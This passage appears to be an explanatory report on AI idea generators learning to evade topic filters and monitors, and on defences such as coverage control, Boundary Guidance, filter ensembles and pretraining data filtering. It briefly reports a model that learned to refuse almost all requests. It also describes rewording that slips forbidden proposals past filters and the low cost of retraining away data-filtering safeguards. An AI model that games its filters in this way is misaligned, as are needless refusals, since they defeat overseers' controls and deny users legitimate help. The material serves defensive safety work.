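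To apply the same test to accepted ideas, an operator can rank them by novelty and count each permitted idea as 1 and each forbidden one as 0. In the audit example, 95 percent of the most novel tenth are permitted, compared with 98.6 percent overall, so the tail excess is −3.6 percentage points. That is a reason not to rely on novelty alone, but it isn't evidence that the generator has learned to evade the filter, because an untrained generator can produce the same pattern. The result also applies only to the number of candidates tested, since a fault in the top 0.1 percent of scores has little effect until that number approaches 1,000.

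### Following an idea into later stages

A vague proposal becomes easier to judge when a research system starts to carry it out. The toy company's "story layer" doesn't mention advertising to children, but the system might later buy space in a games app, select users under ten and count requests for the building set. A monitor that checks each step separately could approve all three.

*SciTrace*, published in June 2026, adds a memory of earlier warnings to the SafeScientist pipeline. It keeps a running risk level as a project moves from idea to experiment, paper and final review. The most serious warning so far sets the level, and certain combinations of warnings raise it further. Before each tool call runs, a second component examines it together with all earlier calls, and can allow it, block it or suggest a safer alternative.

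The team tested SciTrace on 80 tasks in which SafeScientist's monitor had approved every tool call but GPT-4o judged the whole sequence unsafe. SciTrace flagged at least one call in 63 of them, or 78.8 percent. It did worst in information science, where it caught 9 of 14. In a separate comparison using one language model, looking at the history of calls raised the share of safe tool calls from 78.1 to 89.7 percent. Carrying warnings between stages raised it only to 79.2 percent, and doing both raised it to 92.5 percent.

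The 80 tasks were ones that SafeScientist had missed, so the 78.8 percent isn't a general detection rate. That figure also depends on GPT-4o's judgement. In an informal check on 60 tasks, GPT-4o's scores correlated with human labels at about 0.81 in biology and chemistry, but only about 0.62 in physics and materials science. The extra checks made each run 37 to 44 percent slower. SciTrace finds relevant past safety checks by matching keywords, so it can overlook a risk described in different words.

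### One set of measurements, two explanations

Suppose the charity trains its generator and records these invented results:

| Measurement | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Training filter's pass rate | 82% | 95% |
| Held-out filter's pass rate | 81% | 86% |
| Share of proposals scoring just below the threshold | 3% | 12% |
| Share of accepted proposals that fail after restatement | 2% | 7% |

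The generator may still be producing marketing plans, but in different words. The held-out filter recognizes some of them, many score just low enough to pass, and they turn out to be about marketing when restated in plain language.

But the generator may instead have dropped the marketing plans and started proposing more studies of why teenagers drink cola or give it up. The charity permits these studies, but they resemble forbidden ones. The held-out filter wrongly blocks many of them, and their scores fall just below the training filter's threshold. Restating them makes the word "cola" more prominent, so the training filter then blocks some of them too. All four measurements fit this explanation as well as the other one.

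One can compare the trained generator's proposals with similar-scoring ones from before training, as Langevin and colleagues did for molecules. This would show whether the two filters already disagreed about such proposals, but not which filter was right.

To find out, the charity can draw 60 proposals at random from those that the training filter accepts and the held-out filter blocks. Experts who don't know the scores then work out what each project would involve. If 48 of the 60 are marketing plans, the generator is getting forbidden work past the training filter. The gap between the pass rates means there are at least 90 such disputed proposals per 1,000, so about 72 or more would be forbidden, over 7 percent of those accepted. If only 3 of the 60 are marketing plans, the held-out filter is mostly wrong about the disputed proposals, and the gap is not a sign of evasion. The experts should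 also read a sample of proposals that both filters accept, because both may miss some of the same marketing plans.

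## Which changes reduce the evasion, and what do they cost?

An operator who finds evasion can change how the loop uses the filter, how the filter works, or what information the generator has. Several of these changes reduce evasion, but none catches every forbidden idea. Most also have drawbacks, such as using more computation, making ideas less novel, or blocking permitted ideas.

### Should passing the filter earn a reward?

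The operator can stop rewarding the generator for passing the filter and apply the filter only to finished ideas. As with the molecule generator GEGL, the generator then can't learn to exploit the filter, but it also doesn't learn to avoid the forbidden subject.

That matters little for the charity. Its filter blocks 185 of every 1,000 proposals, so it needs to generate about 1,230 to end up with 1,000, and only 0.6 percent of the accepted proposals are forbidden. If most users asked for help selling soft drinks, so that 90 percent of proposals were forbidden, and the filter's error rates stayed the same, a third of the accepted proposals would be forbidden. The charity would also have to generate more than seven proposals for each one it accepted.

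In that situation, training on the verdicts may be worth the risk. Suppose training cuts the forbidden share of proposals from 90 to 10 percent, but the filter then misses half of the forbidden ones. Contamination still falls from 33 to about 6 percent. Training helps much less if the generator starts at 10 percent. If training cuts that share to 1 percent and the filter then misses half of the forbidden proposals, contamination stays close to 0.6 percent, but the charity now has a generator that is better at evasion.

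Removing the filter from the reward may make forbidden ideas more common if the reward still includes novelty, because even the ideas the filter would have blocked then earn their full novelty reward. An operator who trains on novelty therefore needs some penalty for forbidden ideas.

### Limiting how strongly selection favours some ideas

Even without training, ranking accepted ideas by novelty can amplify the filter's mistakes. Wachi and colleagues prove that an operator can limit this by keeping the choice close to a random pick from the accepted ideas, which they call coverage control. Let π₀(x) be the chance of picking idea x at random from the accepted ideas, and π(x) its chance under the operator's actual rule. The coverage coefficient is

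C = Σ π(x)² / π₀(x).

It equals 1 for a random pick and grows as the rule concentrates on fewer ideas. Picking at random from the most novel tenth, for example, gives C = 10. If c is the contamination, the forbidden share of the picks differs from c by at most

√((C − 1) × c × (1 − c)).

To see why, let w(x) = π(x)/π₀(x) be the factor by which the rule multiplies an idea's probability. The forbidden share equals c plus the covariance between w and a variable that is 1 for forbidden ideas and 0 for permitted ones. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which here are √(C − 1) and √(c(1 − c)).

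If 0.1 percent of accepted ideas are forbidden, a coverage coefficient of 2 caps the forbidden share of the output at about 3.3 percent, and a coefficient of 10 caps it at about 9.6 percent. Picking the best of 1,000 accepted ideas has a coefficient of about 500, which raises the cap to 71 percent. Coverage control limits how much this contamination is amplified but doesn't remove it, so even a random pick is forbidden 0.1 percent of the time.

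These caps describe the worst case. With a coefficient of 2, the forbidden share reaches 3.3 percent only if the rule makes every forbidden idea about 33 times as likely and treats all permitted ideas alike. An operator can prevent this by limiting w directly. If no idea is more than ten times as likely as in a random pick, the forbidden share can't exceed ten times the contamination, or 1 percent. Picking at random from the most novel tenth of ideas meets this limit.

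The cautious rule that Wachi and colleagues tested uses a sliding scale. It multiplies each accepted idea's chance by

max(0, (score − λ)/β),

where a larger β makes the choice more even, and λ takes whatever value makes the chances add up to 1. For a novelty score between 0 and 1, the coefficient can't exceed 1 + 1/β, so β = 1/9 guarantees a coefficient of at most 10.

The cautious rule produces less novel ideas than picking the best of 1,000. If the accepted ideas' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a random pick averages 0.5, the cautious rule with β = 1/9 averages 0.84, and the best of 1,000 averages 0.999. But the rule makes no idea more than about 4.2 times as likely, so the forbidden share stays below about 0.42 percent. If the forbidden ideas had the highest scores, the best of 1,000 would be forbidden 63 percent of the time.

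Coverage control protects against a score that favours forbidden ideas, but it can do harm when the score favours permitted ones, as the Skywork reward model did in the language-model experiments.

The limit also loosens quickly if the operator resets it every round. Suppose each round's winners become the baseline for the next, and descendants share their parents' status as forbidden or permitted. With a coefficient of 2 per round, the cap rises from 3.3 percent after one round to 21 percent after two and 62 percent after three. The operator should therefore compare the final picks with the original generator's accepted ideas.

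### Penalizing unfamiliar ideas

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, propose another way to make best-of-N selection more careful. They lower the score of any answer unlike those the reward model can be expected to judge well. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. Its predictions are poor for unusual answers, so the size of its error, α, indicates how unfamiliar an answer is. The operator then picks the answer with the highest value of

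reward − λα,

where λ now sets the strength of the penalty.

A test of the penalty used a language model of 3 billion parameters that answered school mathematics problems. When the reward model alone chose among the answers, accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent, then fell to 71.5 percent as the number of answers grew to 512. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6 percent and was still 81.1 percent at 512. On a much harder set of reasoning tasks, the reward model was so misleading that accuracy at 512 answers was 1.7 percent. The penalty raised this to 11.0 percent, but ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked best, at 22.1 percent.

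The method is awkward for an idea generator because it penalizes what a novelty score rewards. Its name, "caution", refers to curiosity, an older technique that uses the same kind of prediction error as a bonus for exploring new situations. If an operator calculated the novelty score and the penalty from the same error and weighted them equally, they would cancel out. With a smaller weight, the penalty would still lower the scores of the most original permitted ideas.

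An operator could instead use unfamiliarity to decide which ideas people should read. The small network would learn the topic filter's representation of ordinary proposals, and any accepted idea with a large error would go to a reader before anyone acted on it. This wouldn't block original ideas, but it would take up readers' time. It would also miss forbidden ideas in ordinary wording, such as a marketing plan that reads like a typical education project. Yu and colleagues tested answers that were either right or wrong, so their results don't show how well the penalty would find a topic filter's mistakes.

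### Remembering blocked ideas

If the operator archives blocked ideas as well as accepted ones, a forbidden idea that gets through no longer looks new just because the filter blocked earlier versions of it.

However, the filter's false rejections go into the archive too. Of the 185 proposals that the charity's filter blocks, 95 are forbidden and 90 are permitted, so nearly half of the new entries would be mistakes. They would lower the novelty scores of similar permitted ideas. For example, if the filter blocked some versions of a study of teenagers who give up cola, the versions that passed would score as less novel. People could check blocked ideas before storing them, but the charity would have to read 185 of every 1,000 proposals.

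The list of rejected ideas can also be dangerous, because a system that works near a hazardous subject would build up a sorted collection of the ideas its operator least wants anyone to have. The novelty check needs only distances, so the operator could store embeddings without the text and keep them out of the generator's prompts. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because programs can reconstruct much of a short text from its embedding. A safer option is to keep only a count of attempts in each broad category, so that a category full of blocked ideas no longer looks like a gap. With only these counts, though, the system can't recognize a particular idea when it is reworded.

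### Training the generator to avoid the threshold

Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, train the generator on the filter's score but don't reward it for passing. Their method, Boundary Guidance, rewards answers whose scores are far from the threshold in either direction. They argue that training a generator to pass produces answers just below the threshold, where the filter is least reliable. With a threshold of 0.5, the reward is

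R = u + |t − 0.5|,

where u is a usefulness score from a separate reward model and t is the filter's estimate that the answer is unsafe.

A filtered system can show answers that are clearly safe and block those that are clearly unsafe. Ball and Haupt prove that if showing an answer becomes less valuable, and blocking it more valuable, as its unsafe score rises, then the system as a whole is worth least for answers that score exactly at the best threshold, where showing and blocking are equally valuable.

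They trained four language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 7,880 prompts, which included ordinary instructions, harmful questions and attempts to trick the model. A separate language model then judged what the whole system showed the user. It counted a blocked answer as completely harmless and completely unhelpful. The table shows average harmfulness.

| Model | Before training | Boundary Guidance | Without the usefulness score | Prompt-aware version |
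|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

The standard method reduced harmfulness in all four models. Helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose by 0.03 to 0.13 in three of them and fell by 0.05 in the largest, though that fall was not significant.

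Trained without the usefulness score, the smallest model learned to refuse almost everything. Its harmfulness nearly vanished, but its helpfulness on harmless requests fell from 3.14 to 1.24. The false rejections now came from the generator instead of the filter, so a blocking rate wouldn't reveal them.

The prompt-aware version rewarded the model for clearly unsafe answers to unsafe prompts, on the theory that the filter would catch them more easily. The model produced more explicit harmful answers, and the filter still missed some. Harmfulness rose in three of the four models, and helpfulness fell in all four.

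The filter's strength also mattered. Ball and Haupt trained the 7-billion-parameter model with two smaller filters, again without the usefulness score. With one filter, harmfulness fell from 0.46 to 0.11, but helpfulness also fell, from 2.99 to 2.10. With the other, harmfulness fell from 0.50 to 0.14 and helpfulness from 3.02 to 2.71.

The experiments compare trained models with untrained ones. They don't include a model trained only to pass the filter, so they don't test whether such training pushes answers towards the threshold, or whether Boundary Guidance works better. Each result comes from a single training run.

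The main weakness for an idea generator is the filter's confident mistakes. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that the method could make these more common. The toy company's proposals show how this could happen. The last column adds the novelty score instead of the usefulness score.

| Proposal | Filter score | Distance from 0.5 | Distance plus novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original advertisement to children | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
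| "Young fans" version | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| "Early learners" version | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| "Story layer" version | 0.11 | 0.39 | 1.17 |
| Advertisement to grandparents | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.35 |

If the reward depended only on distance, the original advertisement would get the highest reward, and the filter would block it. Once novelty counts too, the "story layer" gets the highest reward by a wide margin, although it hides the forbidden work best. The grandparents idea gets the lowest, so the generator would learn to avoid a permitted idea because its wording resembles a forbidden one. Boundary Guidance should work better when most of a filter's mistakes are near its threshold.

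### A stricter threshold and a retrained filter

The simplest change to the filter is to make it block more. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. A language model added one sentence to short pieces of fan fiction, and a classifier blocked any sentence in which a character seemed to be injured, after which the system tried again. With a very strict threshold, the share of added sentences with an injury fell from 2.4 percent to about 0.003 percent on ordinary stories.

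The classifier also blocked about a quarter of the harmless continuations, but readers still preferred the filtered version 49.3 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Losing some continuations did little harm because a story can usually continue in many ways.

Research ideas are harder to replace, because a strict filter first removes the permitted ideas closest to the restricted topic. Suppose 50 of the charity's 900 permitted proposals are health studies about soft drinks. A stricter filter might block 45 of these and 180 of the other 850. That is also a quarter of the permitted proposals, but the charity loses nine tenths of the research most relevant to its concerns about sweetened drinks.

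Ziegler and colleagues then tried to fix the classifier's mistakes by retraining it on examples it missed. People first wrote descriptions of injuries that got past it, and a language model paraphrased them. Later, people used a tool that suggested replacement words. The team also trained the classifier on the harmless examples found in the process. They kept the total amount of training data constant so that any gain would come from better examples rather than more of them.

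People using the tool took about twice as long to find a new miss in the final classifier as in the original one. The final classifier also caught many of the examples that earlier versions had missed, and most of the examples it still missed were ones that earlier versions had missed too. On ordinary stories, each version missed two or three of 2,447 injuries, which is too few to show an improvement. The false rejection rate hardly changed, ranging from 24.5 to 27.8 percent, so retraining didn't make the filter stricter with harmless text.

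The team later concluded that the project had fallen well short of its aim. One member, using the same tool, took about 40 minutes to find a blatant injury that the final classifier missed. The team suspected the classifier had partly learned to recognize the style of the attacks, and thought they should have retrained it much more often, on smaller batches.

Topic filters face the same problem if the generator keeps training against them, because each repair makes the remaining blind spots more rewarding. Finding the misses is also slow. At a contamination of 0.6 percent, experts who read accepted proposals at random find about one miss in every 163, which takes 27 hours at ten minutes per proposal. They can find misses much faster by reading proposals that the main filter accepts but a held-out filter blocks. But if the operator trains the main filter on these disagreements, the held-out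 filter stops being an independent check, and the operator needs a new one.

### Using more than one filter

A second filter helps only by catching forbidden ideas that the first one misses. Suppose two filters each miss 5 percent of forbidden ideas, and 3 percent get past both. Blocking every idea that either filter flags reduces the misses from 5 to 3 percent. If the filters' mistakes were independent, the misses would fall to 0.25 percent.

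The second filter also adds false rejections. The table assumes that each filter wrongly blocks 10 percent of permitted ideas, independently of the other.

| Rule | Forbidden ideas missed | Permitted ideas blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 5% | 10% |
| Block if either filter objects | 3% | 19% |
| Block only if both filters object | 7% | 1% |

With 100 forbidden and 900 permitted proposals, blocking every proposal that either filter flags catches 2 more forbidden proposals than one filter alone, but also blocks 81 more permitted ones. That might be acceptable for a dangerous subject, but not for soft drinks. A third filter that misses the same ideas would only block more permitted proposals. If the generator trains against both filters, the 3 percent of forbidden ideas that both miss is likely to grow, because training rewards those ideas.

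The charity could instead block only the proposals that both filters flag and have people read those that only one flags. If the readers make no mistakes, misses fall to 3 percent and false rejections to 1 percent. They would have to read about 166 of every 1,000 proposals.

Some deployed systems first use a filter that needs little computation, then run a stronger one only on what the first flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an Anthropic system of this kind that screens conversations with language models. The first stage is a simple probe of the model's internal activity, and the second combines a probe with a separate classifier that reads the request and answer together. Of the four designs compared, this one was the most robust to attack and used the least computation. But the second stage can't catch a forbidden idea that the first doesn't flag, so the first has to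 flag generously.

Such filters now need far less computation and refuse fewer harmless requests. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on computer chips for language models, collects Anthropic's published figures. The first version of Anthropic's filter reduced the success rate of 10,000 artificial attacks from 86 to 4.4 percent. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7 percent more computation. A later version refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests over a month, and Anthropic says it needs roughly 1 percent more computation.

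Those rates come from ordinary traffic, most of which is probably far from any restricted subject. If one harmless request in 1,000 is close to a restricted subject, a filter could block half of those and still refuse only 0.05 percent of harmless requests overall. An idea generator for nutrition research or biology may often work close to restricted subjects, so its operator should measure false rejections there separately.

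### Judging what the project commits people to do

A filter is hard to evade if its verdict depends on something that can't change unless the work does. The study of rules whose subjects adapt to them is called strategic classification. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) distinguishes gaming, which changes only what the rule measures, from improvement, which also changes the outcome the rule is meant to predict. It proves that designing a rule to encourage improvement requires working out which features cause the outcome and which merely accompany it.

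The toy company's harmless projects tend to be mildly worded, but the wording isn't what makes them harmless. The company could therefore require every proposal to state the audience's age, where the videos will run, what they will show and what staff will measure, and have the filter judge only those entries.

These entries are still text, and a generator can learn to write acceptable ones. They limit evasion only if they bind the people who carry out the project. If the "story layer" proposal lists its audience as adults at an architecture museum, the company can pay only for screens at the museum. The generator can still write a false entry, but that will not get the videos shown to children.

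A filter that blocks every incomplete form would reject deliberately vague proposals, but also many good ones that don't yet have a definite audience or method. The company could instead let incomplete ideas through for discussion and require the details before it spends money. That avoids many false rejections, but it protects only against carrying out forbidden work. The check comes too late if the idea itself is dangerous, as with some hazardous research.

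### Removing a subject from the training data

The operator can also try to keep the generator from learning about the forbidden subject. Developers do this by filtering the training data before they train the model. A model trained without text about soft-drink marketing should be unlikely to propose a good campaign in any wording.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. The model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33 percent, and it kept its useful abilities. On a test where guessing scores 25 percent, a drop of that size would take a model from 55 to 45 percent.

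*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a similar experiment with biology texts that could be used for good or harm. The filters removed about 8 to 9 percent of the training data, according to the University of Oxford (2025), whose researchers took part. The models' general abilities were unaffected, and their lack of knowledge persisted through up to 10,000 steps of further training on the removed subject. These filters also reject some harmless texts by mistake, so the model is never trained on them.

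The UK AI Security Institute and several universities took part in a more detailed study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers removed either all viral proteins or only certain groups from the training data, then trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters to fill in missing parts of protein sequences.

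Removing viral proteins from the training data selectively weakened predictions about those proteins, especially in larger models. One test measured the rank correlation between the predicted effects of mutations and laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in unfiltered models but by only 0.071 in filtered ones. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both, so there was little sign of over-blocking.

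Proteins are easier to sort than ideas, because databases record which organism each one comes from. Subjects in ordinary text have much less clear boundaries. In *The Value of Not Knowing*, fluoride complicated an effort to remove dental hygiene from a model's training data, because it is strongly associated with teeth but also has many other uses that the model should still learn about.

### Does further training bring the knowledge back?

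Maiwald and colleagues recovered nearly all of the performance lost to filtering by training the models further on the removed data. The cost rose with the size of the model, but even the largest needed less than 80 dollars' worth of computing. They also estimate that one training run to undo the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about 50 dollars. This is in tension with the Oxford announcement, in which a co-author of the study said that the model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training attempts.

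These estimates assume that someone has a copy of the model and suitable data. Maiwald and colleagues published their method and results but withheld the models, the removed data and the code for further training. The removed data poses the same risk as an archive of blocked ideas.

An operator who controls the generator faces a different risk, which is that ordinary further training in its own loop can undo part of the filtering. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only, its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. That was still 0.091 below an unfiltered model with the same extra training, so the permitted data replaced only some of the missing knowledge.

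Rewards from a topic filter and a novelty score contain less information than laboratory results do. They can make the generator more likely to propose an idea, but they don't teach it facts it has never read. Gaps in its knowledge might therefore be more likely to remain after such training than after training on the removed data, though none of these studies tested this. A system that searches the literature, like Co-Scientist, can get much of the missing knowledge without any training by reading papers on the removed subject before it writes a hypothesis.

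### Ideas from models that don't know the subject

Missing knowledge may also make ideas on the forbidden subject look more novel. *The Value of Not Knowing*, published in November 2026, tried to make models more creative by keeping them ignorant of a subject and then asking them for ideas about it. The team trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch without texts on dental hygiene. They also made 7-billion-parameter models forget a subject by training them further on data that didn't mention it. A much stronger mentor model then developed each idea into a proposal.

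The small model, which had never read about dental hygiene, proposed a mouth-cleaning drone and a "tongue stone" that cleans the teeth as the tongue pushes it around. A language-model judge rated its ideas as more novel but less feasible than those of an ordinary model of the same size. After the mentor worked on them, the difference in feasibility disappeared, but the small model's ideas were still more novel. The larger models also produced more novel ideas in three of four subjects. The exception was backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, which was probably too difficult for them.

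This is a warning for topic restrictions, because the ignorant models didn't avoid the subject when asked about it, and their ideas scored higher on the quality that selection rewards. They also used fewer of the subject's usual words. After the mentor's work, the small model's proposals were less likely than an ordinary model's to mention toothbrushes and floss, and more likely to describe general methods of cleaning. A filter that relied on familiar terms would probably miss more of them.

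The risk depends on what the restriction is meant to prevent. If a forbidden project needs specialist knowledge, proposals from a model without that knowledge may be too vague or impractical to do harm, unless a mentor or search tool fills the gaps. If the project needs only common sense, as advertising toys to children does, the missing knowledge offers little protection. The study always asked for ideas on the missing subject, so it doesn't show how often such a model would turn to that subject unprompted. It may well do so less often, which would reduce the number of forbidden ideas that reach the filter.

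Telling an ordinary model to pretend it has never heard of the subject takes fewer resources but works less well. When the team tried this, the small model sometimes ignored the instruction and sometimes answered with a definition of a toothbrush.
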